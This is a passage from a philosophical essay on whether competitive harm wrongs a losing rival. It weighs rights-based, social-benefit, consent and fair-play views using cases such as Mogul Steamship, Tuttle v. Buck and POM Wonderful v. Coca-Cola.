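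In *Mogul Steamship v McGregor, Gow & Co* (1892), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the same idea to much rougher competition. A group of shipowners had formed an association that excluded the Mogul company. When Mogul sent ships to collect cargo, the association sent more ships and underbid it. The association also gave a 5 percent rebate to merchants who dealt only with its members and threatened to dismiss agents who dealt with Mogul. Mogul sued for conspiracy and lost.

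Lord Bramwell noted that Mogul complained of no trespass, violence, fraud or breach of contract, and held that the association had violated no private right. In the court below, Lord Justice Bowen had given a list of forbidden methods much like Mill's, including fraud, misrepresentation, intimidation and obstruction. He found that the shipowners had used none of them and had only pursued "to the bitter end a war of competition" for the sake of their own trade.

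The cases show that courts can apply the view, but they don't show that it is true. The legal phrase *damnum absque injuria* refers to losses for which the law offers no remedy, but it doesn't explain why the law offers none. In 1938 the United States Supreme Court quoted an older judgment's statement that lacking a right and lacking a remedy go together, but this doesn't help identify which losses violate rights.

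The law has also sometimes given traders the right that B's owner lacks. In another early case, which Noah dates to 1433, a court held a man liable for selling meat in a place where the Prior of Dunstable had a monopoly. The Crown granted many such monopolies in the Middle Ages. The cartel that won in *Mogul* would now probably break Britain's Competition Act 1998. A right not to lose customers to a rival is therefore possible, and anyone who denies that people have one needs an argument.

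### Losses that pass through prices

Economists distinguish two kinds of loss in a way that seems to support the view. Pecuniary externalities reach a person only through prices and sales, while technological externalities use up or destroy real resources. Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, illustrates the difference in a textbook passage that Cornell quotes. If A opens a petrol station opposite B's and takes some of B's revenue, B is worse off, but society as a whole is no poorer because the money has only moved to A. If A destroyed B's pumps instead, society would lose the pumps.

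The same is true of the two shops. A's owner and the customers together gained slightly more than B's owner lost. If A's owner had burned B's stock instead, the goods would be gone.

The economists' distinction does not match the boundary of people's rights, however. If A's owner takes $70,000 from B's till, the money has only changed hands, as in Posner's example, yet this is plainly theft. (Economists have other objections to theft, such as the effort wasted on burglary and locks.) The dentist who treats his patient's teeth in secret may leave the world better off and still violate a right. The distinction explains why a government that cares about total wealth need not worry much about B's loss, but not why B's owner has no complaint of her own.

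Even as a claim about total wealth, it needs qualifying. Lord Bramwell mocked people who favored building a second railway beside an existing one on the grounds that only the two companies would suffer, as if the community's wealth were separate from its members' wealth. If A and B both fit out shops when the town needs only one, some of the money they spend is wasted, whoever wins the customers.

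### The charge of circularity

Wright argues that Ripstein's distinction between a person's means and the context in which she acts cannot establish what he wants it to. Suppose I mean to buy milk this evening at the only shop I can reach, and somebody else takes the last quart. I still have my money, but I can no longer use it for the end I chose, so my freedom seems to have shrunk by Ripstein's own definition. We don't think the other customer wronged me, but Wright says this is because we already assume I was not entitled to find milk there. We might think differently if the shop were the only source of fresh food for miles.

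Ripstein could say that freedom is only the capacity to use whatever one is entitled to use. Wright replies that this is circular, because Ripstein was supposed to derive people's entitlements from their freedom.

The same difficulty arises for B. Before the price cut, B's owner could use her shop to earn a living, and afterwards she could not. Calling her customers part of the context rather than part of her means assumes that she has no right to their trade.

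The fact that customers are people answers part of this objection. A right to their trade would be a right over their choices and their money, which almost everyone agrees belong to them. But B's owner could claim only a right that A not lure them away. People sometimes have rights of this sort. In *Mogul*, Lord Bramwell mentions an old case about firing guns to frighten birds away from a decoy, a pond where someone was trapping them. The trapper didn't own the wild birds, but he still had a right against the gunfire. So the fact that B's owner has no right to her customers doesn't show that A may draw them away in any way it likes.

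A defender of the view must also claim that A is free to set the price of its own goods. Owning something doesn't by itself give that freedom, since the Prior of Dunstable's rivals didn't have it over their own meat. I think the best argument for the freedom is fairness to newcomers.

Everyone in town can be free to set prices at the same time. A right for every shop to keep its present customers would protect the shops that opened first and shut out later ones, whatever they had to offer. This argument gives some support to Ripstein's conclusion without assuming it. But it depends on a judgment about which way of distributing freedom is fairer, and he needed no such judgment when the only question was whether A had touched anything that belonged to B.

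### Swimmers and basketball players

Another problem with Dworkin's lanes is that many competitors spend much of their time getting in each other's way. Agmon (2023), in *Liberal Democracy, Competition, and the Institutional Limits of Markets*, distinguishes two kinds of competition. In parallel competition, each competitor does as well as she can on her own, and the results are compared afterwards. Sprinters keep to their lanes, and ski jumpers can even compete at different times and places. In friction competition, contestants have to deal with one another's interference to win. A basketball team is supposed to block shots and steal the ball, and it can't score a meaningful basket with no opponent on the court. If a game ends 78–67, each team's score depends partly on how the other team played.

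Agmon's main example of parallel competition is a perfectly competitive market. Two falafel shops on the same street affect each other's revenue, but he thinks they do so only in the way that one runner's speed affects another's chance of winning. His main example of friction competition is a court case, in which each side tries to refute the other's arguments.

Dworkin's picture of rivals in separate lanes fits only parallel competition. A basketball player who blocks a shot gets in another player's way on purpose, and the shooter still has no complaint. So losing may violate no right in friction competition either, but separate lanes cannot be the reason. The rules of the game seem to matter more. A punch that would wrong a basketball player is an ordinary part of boxing, although both sports involve friction and a boxer owns his body as much as a basketball player does.

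The image of lanes may also fit trade poorly. Agmon describes an idealised market and considers the objection that real firms "duel with one another" and run price-cutting campaigns. He replies that his distinction would still help us see which parts of a market are parallel and which are not. In an article based on a 2026 book chapter, Agmon and Bagg say some friction between firms is inevitable. A firm can profit by making better products, but also by undermining its competitors, for example through predatory pricing, which means selling very cheaply to drive a rival out.

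The shipowners in *Mogul* sent extra ships to the port because Mogul had sent some, so they were not acting independently of their rival. A's conduct is partly independent of B. Its lower prices might have attracted customers even if B had never existed, but adverts aimed at B's customers make sense only because B exists.

Ripstein's version handles these cases better. The association used its members' ships, paid rebates out of its members' money and threatened to end its own dealings with agents. It acted against Mogul at every step without damaging or using anything that Mogul owned. If that is enough to show that Mogul was not wronged, Ripstein can explain the result without lanes. But his explanation also covers conduct that is much harder to defend.

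### The spiteful barber shop

*Tuttle v. Buck* reached the Supreme Court of Minnesota in 1909. As Noah describes the case, a barber with a profitable business in a small town refused to rent a building from Buck. Angered, Buck set up and financed a rival barber shop to drive him out of business, and succeeded. The court sided with the barber. Four years earlier, the legal scholar James Barr Ames had imagined a similar case, in which a man opens a shop solely to ruin another trader, doesn't care how much he loses, and plans to close it once he succeeds.

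Buck spent his own money and left the barber's chairs and razors alone. On Ripstein's account, Buck only changed the context in which the barber worked. If that is all that matters, the barber has no more complaint against Buck than B's owner has against A.

Some lawyers would have accepted this view. In *Tuttle v. Buck*, Elliott (1909), who wrote the court's opinion, began with the view that the law "deals only with externals", so a bad motive cannot turn a lawful act into a civil wrong. He cited Lord Watson, who had said in an English case of 1898 that the law ignores motive except in crimes. On this view, Buck behaved badly but wronged nobody. That is hard to believe, because the barber seems to have a grievance that his neighbours don't share, even if everyone in town thinks less of Buck.

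A more promising reply is that Buck abused his liberty to compete, and that this abuse is a separate wrong. The barber had no right to his customers, so losing them to an ordinary competitor would not have wronged him, but Buck wronged him by setting out to ruin him for its own sake. Larissa Katz defends a similar principle about property, under which an owner who acts from spite can abuse her right. *Abuse of Property Right Without Political Foundations*, a response to Katz, broadly agrees with her but denies that the principle depends on her theory of ownership. If that is correct, it helps this reply, because Buck misused his freedom to trade as much as anything he owned.

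Taken literally, "abuse of a liberty" makes little sense, because if Buck had a duty not to open that shop, he was never at liberty to open it. Anyone who defends the idea has to reply that the liberty to compete is narrower than it looked, and then explain why it stops where it does.

Noah says the law treats competition as a privilege, meaning an exemption from a general rule against intentionally interfering with other people's interests. Buck's method and motive took him outside the exemption. This explanation gives the right result, but a defender of the no-right view can't use it. If intentional interference is wrong unless something exempts it, then B's owner did have a claim against A, and A may act only because of the privilege. Noah quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who based the privilege on the assumption that free competition "is worth more to society than it costs".

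Dworkin's argument provides a better explanation. He argued that losers have no right against competitive harm, because nobody could lead a life if they did. But people could still lead their lives under a ban on spite shops. Buck would have lost only the pleasure of ruining the barber, not a career or income. The ban also wouldn't be unfair to newcomers who wanted to earn a living. The reasons for denying B's owner a right against A therefore don't apply to the barber, and he can have a right against Buck that doesn't threaten ordinary competition.

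So the reply works for Dworkin, but it is much more costly for Ripstein. If people can wrong the barber only by damaging or using what is his, a bad motive cannot make the difference, because Buck did neither. Ripstein must either say that the barber suffered no wrong or admit that there are more kinds of wrong than he allowed. I think he should admit it. (Cornell goes further and denies that a wrong always requires the violation of a right.)

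The exception covers only people like Buck, who would have no reason to trade at all if their victim were not there. It does not apply to A, whose owner wanted more profit, or to a shopkeeper who would be pleased to see her rival fail but is also trying to make a living.

It also leaves out anyone who sets out to ruin a rival for money. The shipowners in *Mogul* may have had nothing against the company, but they wanted it gone because their profits would be safer without it. Lord Esher, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, thought they had wronged Mogul by cutting their rates far below anything that trade could justify. Lord Bramwell disagreed, saying that a village shopkeeper could sell something at cost just to make his only rival stop selling it, without being liable for the loss. Being ruined for profit was no better for Mogul than being ruined out of spite, so if the difference in motive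 matters, it must be because competing for profit has a value that spite lacks.

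## The view that competition is licensed by the good it does

Competing for profit might have that value because it benefits other people. If so, those benefits could explain why A's owner may do what Buck may not. On this view, anyone who harms a rival must justify the harm, and taking part in a valuable competition is a good justification. Ripstein and Dworkin think the winner needs no justification unless he has interfered with something the loser had a right to control.

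Holmes stated the view in his dissent in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Vegelahn v. Guntner* (1896). Strikers had posted two men outside a Boston factory to talk people out of working there, and the majority banned the patrol. Holmes agreed that people who combine to damage a man's business, and succeed, must justify the harm, but he thought courts accepted such justifications all the time. For centuries it had been legal for a man to set up a business in a country town too small for two, even if he meant to ruin the one already there, because people generally believed that free competition did more good than harm.

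This justification applies only when the damage is a means to winning "the battle of trade", not when someone does it for its own sake, so it doesn't cover Buck's barber shop. Under it, a trader may persuade customers to leave a rival, or withhold favours that are his to give, but may not use or threaten force. Within those limits, Holmes thought a large firm could even lower its prices to drive out a smaller one, and he cited *Mogul* with approval. He also admitted that claims about what benefits society can rarely be proved, and that many intelligent people rejected the claim that competition does.

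### Boxers and merchants

Holmes was explaining what courts do. It is less obvious why the benefits to society should justify the competitor's conduct, since the competitor is usually thinking about winning.

Thomas Nagel considers this problem in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), in a passage that Cornell quotes. The book defends the idea that other people's interests give us reasons to act, and a boxer who ignores his opponent's interests looks like an awkward case for it. Nagel replies that there are good reasons for holding the match, and that the fighters would defeat its point by helping each other, because "one cannot win a victory over a complaisant opponent." So each boxer has good reason to concentrate only on winning, while the gloves, the rules on fouls and a doctor who can stop the fight limit the damage.

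Adam Smith had said something similar about merchants, who often do more for society by pursuing their own gain than by trying to do good. Cornell combines the two ideas, arguing that we would never get a better mousetrap if everyone worried about putting the makers of the old one out of business, so it is in everyone's interest to let competitors stop worrying about each other.

Christopher McMahon, whom Cornell also quotes, describes this as a relaxation of the ordinary duty not to harm people. An economy of private firms may need some relaxation to work well. But McMahon points out that a firm can often avoid harming someone without any loss of efficiency, and then there is no economic excuse for the harm. Cornell agrees that every harm to a rival matters morally, even though competition justifies many such harms.

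### A problem left unsolved on purpose

The boxers presumably wanted a fight, but most shopkeepers would be happier without competitors. Heath bases his argument in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007) on that fact.

Heath starts from the view that one of the main jobs of morality is to solve collective action problems, in which people who all pursue their own interests end up worse off than they could have been. For example, two passengers getting off a subway train would each find it convenient to leave a newspaper behind, but neither likes riding in a dirty carriage. If both take their papers, each gets a payoff of 2, and if both leave them, each gets only 1. Yet each passenger does better by littering, whatever the other does. Much of everyday morality, including the rule against littering, solves such problems.

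Competition puts rivals in a collective action problem, where each gains by doing more but all of them are worse off when everyone does. If nobody trains for a race, the most gifted runner will probably win. But the others can improve their chances by training, so she has to train as well. Once everyone trains for three hours a day, someone will try four, and then someone else five. In the end the same runner wins, and all of them have given up a great deal of time.

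Sellers are in much the same position. Suppose two shops charge a high price and both have stock left over at the end of the day. Together they would do best to keep the price up, but each can sell everything by charging slightly less than the other. When one cuts its price, the other has to follow, and they keep cutting until neither has unsold stock and both make less profit.

People usually welcome a way out of a collective action problem, but the law mostly forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. If the two shops agreed to stop undercutting each other, they would probably be breaking antitrust law. Heath argues that this is because outsiders benefit from the problem. Spectators see remarkable running, customers pay less, and everyone can tell more accurately from prices which goods are scarce. Society therefore leaves the problem unsolved on purpose, and Heath thinks it is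 right to do so if outsiders gain more than the competitors lose.

Heath uses the same reasoning to judge tactics. Training and steroids both help one athlete and force the others to follow. But training usually makes athletes healthier, while the drugs do them serious harm in the long run, so only training belongs in a healthy competition. His other example is the 1994 attack on the American figure skater Nancy Kerrigan, when a man hired by associates of her rival Tonya Harding struck her on the leg. Practising harder and injuring Kerrigan are both ways to beat her, but only practising gives the public better skating.

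Heath concludes that no competitive tactic is right or wrong in itself. That is hard to believe about the attack on Kerrigan. She had a right not to be hit, and hitting her would have wronged her even if it had made the sport more exciting. The licence is more plausible if it covers only harms such as a lost title or lost sales, and leaves people's rights against force and fraud unchanged.

Heath asks only that competitors' tactics be consistent with producing the benefits that justify the competition, not that competitors aim at those benefits. He would not want the owner of a petrol station to ask, before cutting prices, how she would like it if the station across the street did the same to her. That question is a good guide for the passengers with the newspapers, but if every station owner acted on it, drivers would pay more for petrol.

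### Why the two shops pass

A's price cut brought gains of $80,000 and a loss of $70,000. If customers had saved $5,000 instead of $20,000, the gains would have been $65,000 and the price cut would have done more harm than good. It would be strange if A's permission depended on this, because A's owner would have done the same thing in both cases and could not have told them apart without seeing B's accounts.

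The licence makes more sense if it applies to the practice of price competition rather than to each price cut separately. As Cornell says, a boxer need not think about the permissible force of each punch. Judging each cut separately would be no better if A's owner could see B's accounts. An owner who went easy on every struggling rival would help keep badly run shops open and prices high, and customers would lose much of the benefit of competition.

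The test is whether people generally do better when traders are free to act in a certain way. Cutting prices passes, and so does advertising the cut. McMahon's limit doesn't count against the adverts, even though A's agent could have placed them where fewer of B's customers would see them. Those customers were paying the higher prices, so they had the most to gain from the news, and sparing B would have cost them money.

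The problem with the lesser-evil justification was that it implied that A owed B's owner compensation. If the licence applies to the practice of competition, A owes nothing, because few people would compete if winners always had to compensate losers, and customers would then lose the benefits for which the practice exists. A's owner also has no duty to cut prices. A single shop that leaves its prices alone does little damage as long as others are free to undercut it, but an agreement among shops not to compete is damaging.

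The verdict could still change if A and B were the only shops in town, because A can now raise its prices and the customers' savings may not last. For Ripstein that would make no difference to whether A wronged B's owner, but it matters a good deal if competition is licensed by the good it does. In A's favour, the cut raised its profits within the year, so it was worth making whether or not B survived. A rule that permits cuts of this kind will usually keep prices down. But if Lord Esher was right about *Mogul*, the shipowners' rates made sense only as a way to get rid of a competitor. A rule that permitted such rates might give merchants cheap freight for a season and expensive freight for years. The licence may therefore not cover some tactics that Holmes accepted, including some peaceful ones.

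### Whom illegitimate tactics wrong

If a firm wins customers with a misleading label, it can't justify its rivals' losses by citing the benefits of competition, because misleading labels don't produce those benefits. The firm has plainly wronged its customers. Cornell argues that it has also wronged its rivals, and he divides the argument into two claims.

He claims that a rival who loses out to illegitimate tactics has standing to complain on her own behalf, and can demand an apology or compensation. Not every wrongful act gives someone that standing. If a man evades his taxes, his neighbours may be indignant, but none of them can demand an apology or compensation from him.

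In the 1970s Lehigh, a property company in Florida, paid for potential buyers to come and stay while they looked at its land. Leroy Azar, a former employee, followed Lehigh's customers, whom he could recognise by their big envelopes of sales literature. He persuaded them to cancel their contracts and buy from him instead. A Florida court held that Azar had unlawfully interfered with Lehigh's business. Cornell thinks Lehigh had reason to resent what Azar did, whether or not it was unlawful.

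The other case was about a juice blend that Coca-Cola sold under its Minute Maid brand, with the words "pomegranate blueberry" in capitals on the label. The blend was 99.4 percent apple and grape juice, 0.3 percent pomegranate and 0.2 percent blueberry. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued for false advertising, and in 2014 the US Supreme Court allowed the suit to go ahead even though Coca-Cola said the label complied with federal food regulations. POM claimed that it had lost sales because Coca-Cola misled shoppers, though Minute Maid had said nothing about POM.

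Many lawyers would say that POM was only a useful enforcer, and that the law lets companies sue because this protects consumers. Cornell replies that the United States has a separate kind of lawsuit for such enforcers. When a private person sues someone for defrauding the government, the damages depend on the government's loss, and the government may take over the case. POM, by contrast, controlled its own suit and sought damages for its own losses. This is good evidence that the complaint is legally POM's, but weaker evidence that it is morally POM's, since a legislature might let injured firms sue just because they have the strongest motive to do so. Azar's case is more persuasive, because one can see without knowing any law why Lehigh would feel cheated.

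### The rights that Cornell rejects

Cornell's independence claim is that no right held by the rival explains why she is wronged. He compares her with someone whose house has been burgled. The householder's property right belongs to her and not to her neighbour. It also guides people in advance, by requiring them to stay out unless she lets them in, and it specifies what the burglar has taken from her. Cornell looks for a right that could do the same for Lehigh or POM.

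Property rights can't explain POM's complaint against Coca-Cola. If POM had owned its customers, it could have objected even if Coca-Cola had won them with real pomegranate juice, but it would have had no grounds to. In 1918 the Supreme Court treated news as a kind of property between two news agencies, after one had sold the other's wartime reports as its own. Cornell doubts that anyone could say the same of customers or market share.

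A more natural suggestion is that competitors have a right that their rivals keep to the rules, just as board game players do. But this right wouldn't cover victims who aren't competitors. The Supreme Court allowed Static Control, which supplied parts to firms that refurbished Lexmark's printer cartridges, to sue Lexmark for misleading its customers. The right would also be violated in cases where Cornell thinks competitors have no complaint, such as when a rival's misleading adverts backfire and hurt only the rival. One could say instead that competitors have a right not to lose out through rule-breaking, but he thinks this only renames the wrong.

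Everyone who benefits from the market may owe it to the others to do their share in keeping its rules, but millions of people would hold the corresponding right, so that right can't explain why POM has a complaint that a fast-food chain lacks. It would also measure the wrong by Coca-Cola's gain, although POM was complaining about its own loss. Cornell also briefly considers a right to compete on equal terms, but a start-up has no right to be as strong as Google.

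He sees a pattern in these failures. If the right belonged to the rival alone, it would give her too much control over her customers. A more modest right would belong to nearly everyone, so she would have no special complaint.

### Harm without a licence

Cornell's own explanation is that a competitor is wronged when she suffers a loss because someone else acted inconsistently with the social value of the competition. If the juice label was misleading, Coca-Cola broke a duty to the public, and POM had a complaint of its own because it lost sales. Public nuisance law works similarly. Someone who blocks a road wrongs the public, but only a person who suffers some special harm from it can sue for damages.

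The account also explains why Lehigh had a complaint when B's owner does not. Cornell quotes Roger Traynor, a Californian judge, who wrote in 1941 that competition justifies luring away a rival's customers if they have no contract with the rival. He thought it doesn't justify inducing people to break contracts, because society gains more from reliable contracts than from that sort of competition. Lehigh's customers, unlike B's, had signed contracts, though the explanation doesn't fit perfectly because federal law gave them three days to change their minds. A union or consumer group can sometimes justify interfering with a contract, for example to protect people's health, so Lehigh's protection depended on why Azar interfered.

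Cornell's independence claim is less secure than the rest of his account. He assumes that people generally have to answer for the harm they do, which seems very close to saying that everyone has a claim not to be harmed without adequate justification. Such a claim would have required Coca-Cola, before it printed the label, to have a good enough reason for costing POM sales. It would also explain why POM had a complaint and the fast-food chain didn't, since only POM suffered the harm.

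Cornell would probably call this another placeholder, because it doesn't give POM control over anything. POM couldn't have permitted Coca-Cola to mislead shoppers, for instance. But that may only be because the shoppers had rights too, which POM couldn't waive. Similarly, if I let you drive across my field, I don't waive my neighbour's right not to be run over.

Who is right about this makes little difference to the case of the two shops. If B's owner has a claim against unjustified harm, A respected it by competing in a way that the practice licenses. If she has no such claim, she also has no complaint. Either way, she has no right against this particular loss, and the first of the three claims in the puzzle is false.

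### Careful drivers

Jonathan Quong uses a similar idea in discussing the careful driver, where the benefits of driving help to determine what rights pedestrians have. This permits prudent driving as a practice, so the driver doesn't have to show that her own trip to the shops was worth the risk. It doesn't permit drunk driving, just as the licence to compete doesn't permit misleading labels.

If the benefits of competition settle shopkeepers' rights in the same way, A's price cut never infringed any right of B's owner. Heath instead thinks that harming a competitor is wrong considered on its own, but that the benefits of the competition as a whole can outweigh the wrong. This is closer to a lesser-evil justification and has some of the same problems. If A had wronged B's owner for a greater good, it would at least owe her an apology. Hardly anyone thinks it does, so Quong's approach fits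 ordinary opinion better.

But driving is easier to defend than competition. Almost everyone benefits from driving, including pedestrians, who rely on ambulances and deliveries. A given pedestrian is very unlikely to be hit, and the driver is trying not to hit her. In trade, some people will almost certainly lose, and their rivals are often trying to make them lose. A shopkeeper can therefore reasonably ask for a better justification than a pedestrian can.

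### Showing that the system works

Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, is sceptical of lawyers, politicians and business people who defend harmful tactics by pointing to the good the system does. One of his challenges, a factual one, is that defenders must explain how people who pursue their own ends produce a good result for everyone, and show that the necessary conditions hold. He asks, for example, how misleading adverts are supposed to make markets efficient.

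The general evidence that competition does good is weaker than one might expect. Economists have proved that a perfectly competitive market is efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. But Heath points out that the proof assumes conditions no real economy meets, such as no pollution or other spillovers, and buyers who know as much as sellers. Making a market slightly more like the ideal doesn't necessarily make it more efficient. Ergen and Kohl (2020), in *Rival views of economic competition*, note that even the effect of competition on prices and innovation remains surprisingly unresolved.

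Individual cases can be just as hard to judge. When Apple was preparing to launch the iPad, Amazon's Kindle had 90 percent of the American e-book market and was selling popular titles for $9.99. Apple offered the big publishers contracts that let them set their own prices and gave them a strong reason to force the same terms on Amazon. According to government experts, average e-book prices rose 23.9 percent in the following year. In 2015 a court of appeals ruled two to one that Apple had broken antitrust law. The dissenting judge thought Apple had arguably helped competition by breaking Amazon's hold on the market. On Cornell's account, whether Apple wronged Amazon depends on whether the majority or the dissenting judge was right.

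The challenge is easier to meet for A. A defender of A's price cut has to show only that people in towns like this one do better if shops are free to undercut each other, not that markets are perfect. Lower prices help customers in an obvious way. Any benefit from cleverer tactics is less direct, and the evidence for it is often poor, so the licence to use them is weaker. Heath accepts much of this. He thinks businesses should not exploit market failures even when doing so is legal, and one of his examples is a "now fat free" label on food that never contained fat.

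It is also unclear which benefits of competition count. In *Did Facebook Cheat?*, Goldwater (2024) objects that Heath's approach can't explain what is wrong with stifling innovation, because a lack of innovation isn't technically a market failure. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Facebook bought Instagram for about $1 billion and WhatsApp for $19 billion to avoid competing with them. If that is true, the public may have missed out on products that were never invented. This is a good objection to judging competition only by efficiency. Cornell can avoid it because he refers to the social value of competition more broadly, but this makes his account less precise about what the licence covers.

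Goldwater also insists that the wrong in cheating lies in the means used, so an athlete who cheats and still loses has done wrong. Cornell can agree, since he claims only that a rival who lost nothing wasn't wronged. His claim seems right for a business whose dishonest adverts fail, but less so for a race, where the other runners might feel insulted by the attempt.

### From a good system to a permitted act

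Applbaum's other challenge is conceptual. A system's good results don't imply that each person in it may do what the system allows. A society may benefit from its members' conflicting beliefs, but this gives nobody a reason to adopt a false belief or to spread claims they think are false. Applbaum adds that lawmakers can be right to allow an action that would be wrong for anyone to perform. Unlike the people who use aggressive tactics, lawmakers who permit them don't deceive or coerce anybody.

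Nagel's boxers suggest a reply. The match has a point only if both fighters try to win, so whatever is good about it is also a reason for each of them to try. False beliefs are different, because people who disagree sincerely can have a good debate. Price competition resembles the boxing match. Customers pay less because somebody cuts a price, so A's owner is doing what makes the system valuable.

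This reply doesn't cover everything a competitive system tolerates. The law may leave some misleading adverts alone because policing them would cost too much, and Heath himself says this doesn't make them ethical. Applbaum thinks the gap between what a system may allow and what a person in it may do is widest where someone deceives, coerces or otherwise violates people. A's agent did none of these things. The challenge is therefore serious for campaign strategists who smear their opponents, but much less so for shops that cut prices.

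### The people who lose

B's owner has lost her livelihood, and she may not be satisfied with A's answer that other people are better off under a system in which this happens. Heath admits that his position is tricky to defend because it treats competitors partly as instruments. Applbaum thinks a justification has to give each person who bears a burden a reason she could reasonably accept, and that adding up the benefits to others is unlikely to be enough.

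Economists usually reply that the winners could compensate the losers, since A and its customers together gained enough to cover B's loss. But they didn't compensate her, and the fact that they could have doesn't reduce her loss.

A better reply, which Ergen and Kohl also report, is that people who lose business to competitors still benefit from competition as consumers. B's owner buys food, clothes and shop fittings at prices that competition keeps down, and she has probably done so all her life. She might have been worse off in a town where every trade was protected, including her own. If that is true of her, it is a reason she could accept. It is probably true of most people, but it is less likely to be true of someone who loses a specialised business at sixty and never earns a decent income again.

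Competition can also be made less harmful to the losers while keeping its benefits. Nagel's boxers have gloves and a doctor, and the fight is no worse for it. Traders have bankruptcy law and, in many countries, unemployment benefits, so someone who loses a business need not lose everything. Taxpayers can fund such support, since charging the winning business for it would discourage people from competing. Where support is missing, the losers have a stronger complaint, but mainly against those who set up the system and not against the rival business.

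Nobody profits from the shopkeeper's ruin in quite the way the complaint suggests, either. Customers benefit when shops try to undercut each other, and they would benefit even more if both shops survived and kept their prices low. Her closure results from that competition but does not itself help them. Still, Heath is right that society deliberately sets shopkeepers against each other, knowing that some will fail.

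B's owner chose to enter this contest, and she took customers from A by the same methods while she could. Many people would think this weakens her complaint more than any benefit to consumers does. Applbaum himself considers fair play the most promising defence of harmful tactics.

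## The view that rivals consent or are bound by fair play

According to the consent view, B's owner had a right not to lose her customers to A but gave it up by opening a shop. Anyone who enters a contest agrees to the risk of losing under its rules, so she has no complaint if she loses.

Consent fits competition better than liability does. Two people can agree to the same contest, so each may try to beat the other and neither owes compensation for winning. Their consent covers only what the rules allow, which explains why a boxer may punch an opponent but a basketball player may not.

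Auctions are another good case. Suppose one person bids $300 for a clock and another bids $310. The loser may be badly disappointed, but she knew the highest bid would win, she raised her hand, and she could have stayed at home. The auctioneer could have turned her away if she had rejected the rule.

People often describe markets as voluntary too. Suttle (2022), in *The puzzle of competitive fairness*, quotes the economist Milton Friedman as saying that people in a market are free to enter or refuse any particular exchange. But Friedman's remark concerns the relation between buyer and seller, which Suttle distinguishes from the relation between rival sellers. A and its customers agreed to trade with each other. B's owner took no part in those sales, so the fact that they were voluntary doesn't show that she agreed to lose them.

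### Carr's poker table

The best-known comparison between business and a game comes from Albert Carr's 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* collects passages in which Carr says that business has the impersonal character of a game and its own ethics. A poker player may bluff a friend out of the rewards of a good hand, and nobody thinks worse of him or of poker. Carr thinks most bluffing in business is no different.

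A university course outline, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, separates Carr's factual claims from his moral ones. The factual claims are that typical business practices break the rules of ordinary morality, that many business people accept this, and that firms which refuse to join in put themselves at a serious disadvantage. Carr concludes that the practices are legitimate. But all three factual claims could be true of bribery in a corrupt port, and the bribery would still be wrong.

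Poker players have in effect agreed to let each other bluff, because bluffing is part of the game they chose to play. They can also choose their stakes and leave the table. A firm that bluffs may deceive customers or employees who did not think they were in a game. Suttle adds that sports exist to recognise or develop particular excellences, while markets exist to allocate goods. A new car is the same car whether its owner bought it or won it at poker. Skill at bluffing is part of what poker tests, but the car trade was not set up to test it.

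Calling a lie a bluff doesn't show that it is permissible either. Applbaum discusses business people who say they haven't broken a promise but merely failed to perform a contract. He replies that an act keeps its ordinary description when a profession gives it a new one, so we can still ask whether breaking the promise was wrong.

A needs much less from the comparison with poker than Carr does, because A's agent deceived nobody. A need only show that B's owner had accepted the risk of losing customers to lower prices. That is still hard to establish. Carr writes that "No one expects poker to be played on the ethical principles preached in churches", but people expect many things they have not agreed to.

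### Expecting a loss and agreeing to it

Applbaum warns against this confusion. He imagines a campaign strategist who distorts an opponent's record to smear her, and pairs weaker and stronger claims that the strategist might make in his own defence. The strategist might say that political opponents expect slander, or that they consent to it; that the rules of politics permit slander, or that fairness to the players morally permits it; that slander does more good than harm overall, or that it leaves nobody worse off on balance. The weaker claim in each pair may be true, but it justifies little. The stronger one would justify a great deal, but Applbaum thinks it is false, and it never follows from the weaker one.

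Shoplifting shows the difference between expectation and consent. B's owner expects some of it and has probably allowed for it in her prices, but that doesn't make the shoplifters innocent. Her expectation is a belief about what others will do, whereas consent would change what they owe her. At most, expecting a loss gave her a chance to prepare for it.

Real consent would be a good defence, but it requires a sign that one agrees to a specific set of terms (Tosi 2018, *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*). The person must also know enough about the terms, and most theorists think that unconscionable terms do not bind her. A politician who files nomination papers gives no sign that she agrees to be slandered. B's owner presumably signed a lease and registered a business, but neither document would have mentioned losing customers to A.

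Opening the shop may itself have been a sign of consent, but her consent doesn't seem to be what permits A to take her customers. If she had put a notice in the window on her first day saying that she did not agree to lose any customers to A, hardly anyone would think that A had to leave its prices alone. Consent does make the difference in boxing. If a boxer announces before the bell that he doesn't agree to be hit, his opponent may not hit him.

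A defender of the consent view could answer that the notice is void because B's owner cannot open a shop while refusing the risks of trade, just as a bidder cannot take part in an auction while forbidding higher bids. But the auctioneer may set conditions because the sale is hers to run, and A does not run the town's trade. If B's owner started with a right to keep her customers, A had no authority to make her give it up as a condition of opening. Society might have that authority, but it would need a good reason to use it. The obvious reason is that competition benefits people, and then those benefits, rather than consent, would explain why A may take her customers.

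Consent also can't explain why A may cause losses to people who never competed with A. When B closes, its sales assistant loses a job, and the café next door loses the lunch trade of B's customers. Neither has a stronger complaint against A than B's owner has. But if her loss were permissible because she chose to compete, their losses would be harder to justify than hers.

Applbaum similarly argues that appeals to consent, including tacit consent, either fail to justify sharper tactics or depend on stringent conditions that real contests are unlikely to meet.

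### Accepting the benefits

A's owner could point out instead that the rules allowed the price cut. Applbaum thinks this proves little by itself, because the rules of a practice need not have any moral merit. His main example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI, later executed him, and then executed members of each defeated faction of the Revolution. Sanson did his job well throughout, but one can still ask whether he should have done it.

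The principle of fair play is supposed to give the rules moral force. Tosi illustrates it with a town where passengers are meant to buy a ticket before boarding the train but nobody checks. Someone who rides without paying wrongs the other passengers, even if he never promised to pay, because he enjoys what their payments make possible. According to H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls, who gave the principle its standard form, people who restrict their freedom for a shared scheme have a right that those who benefit do the same.

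Philosophers normally use this principle to show that someone has a duty, but Applbaum uses it to establish a permission that would not otherwise exist. In the case of the shops, the argument would be that B's owner took customers from A when she opened, and A had to put up with it, so her share of the burdens includes putting up with the same treatment. If she objects when A undercuts her, she is claiming a freedom that she denies to A. The notice in her window would make no difference, just as a passenger can't escape the fare by announcing that he doesn't agree to pay it.

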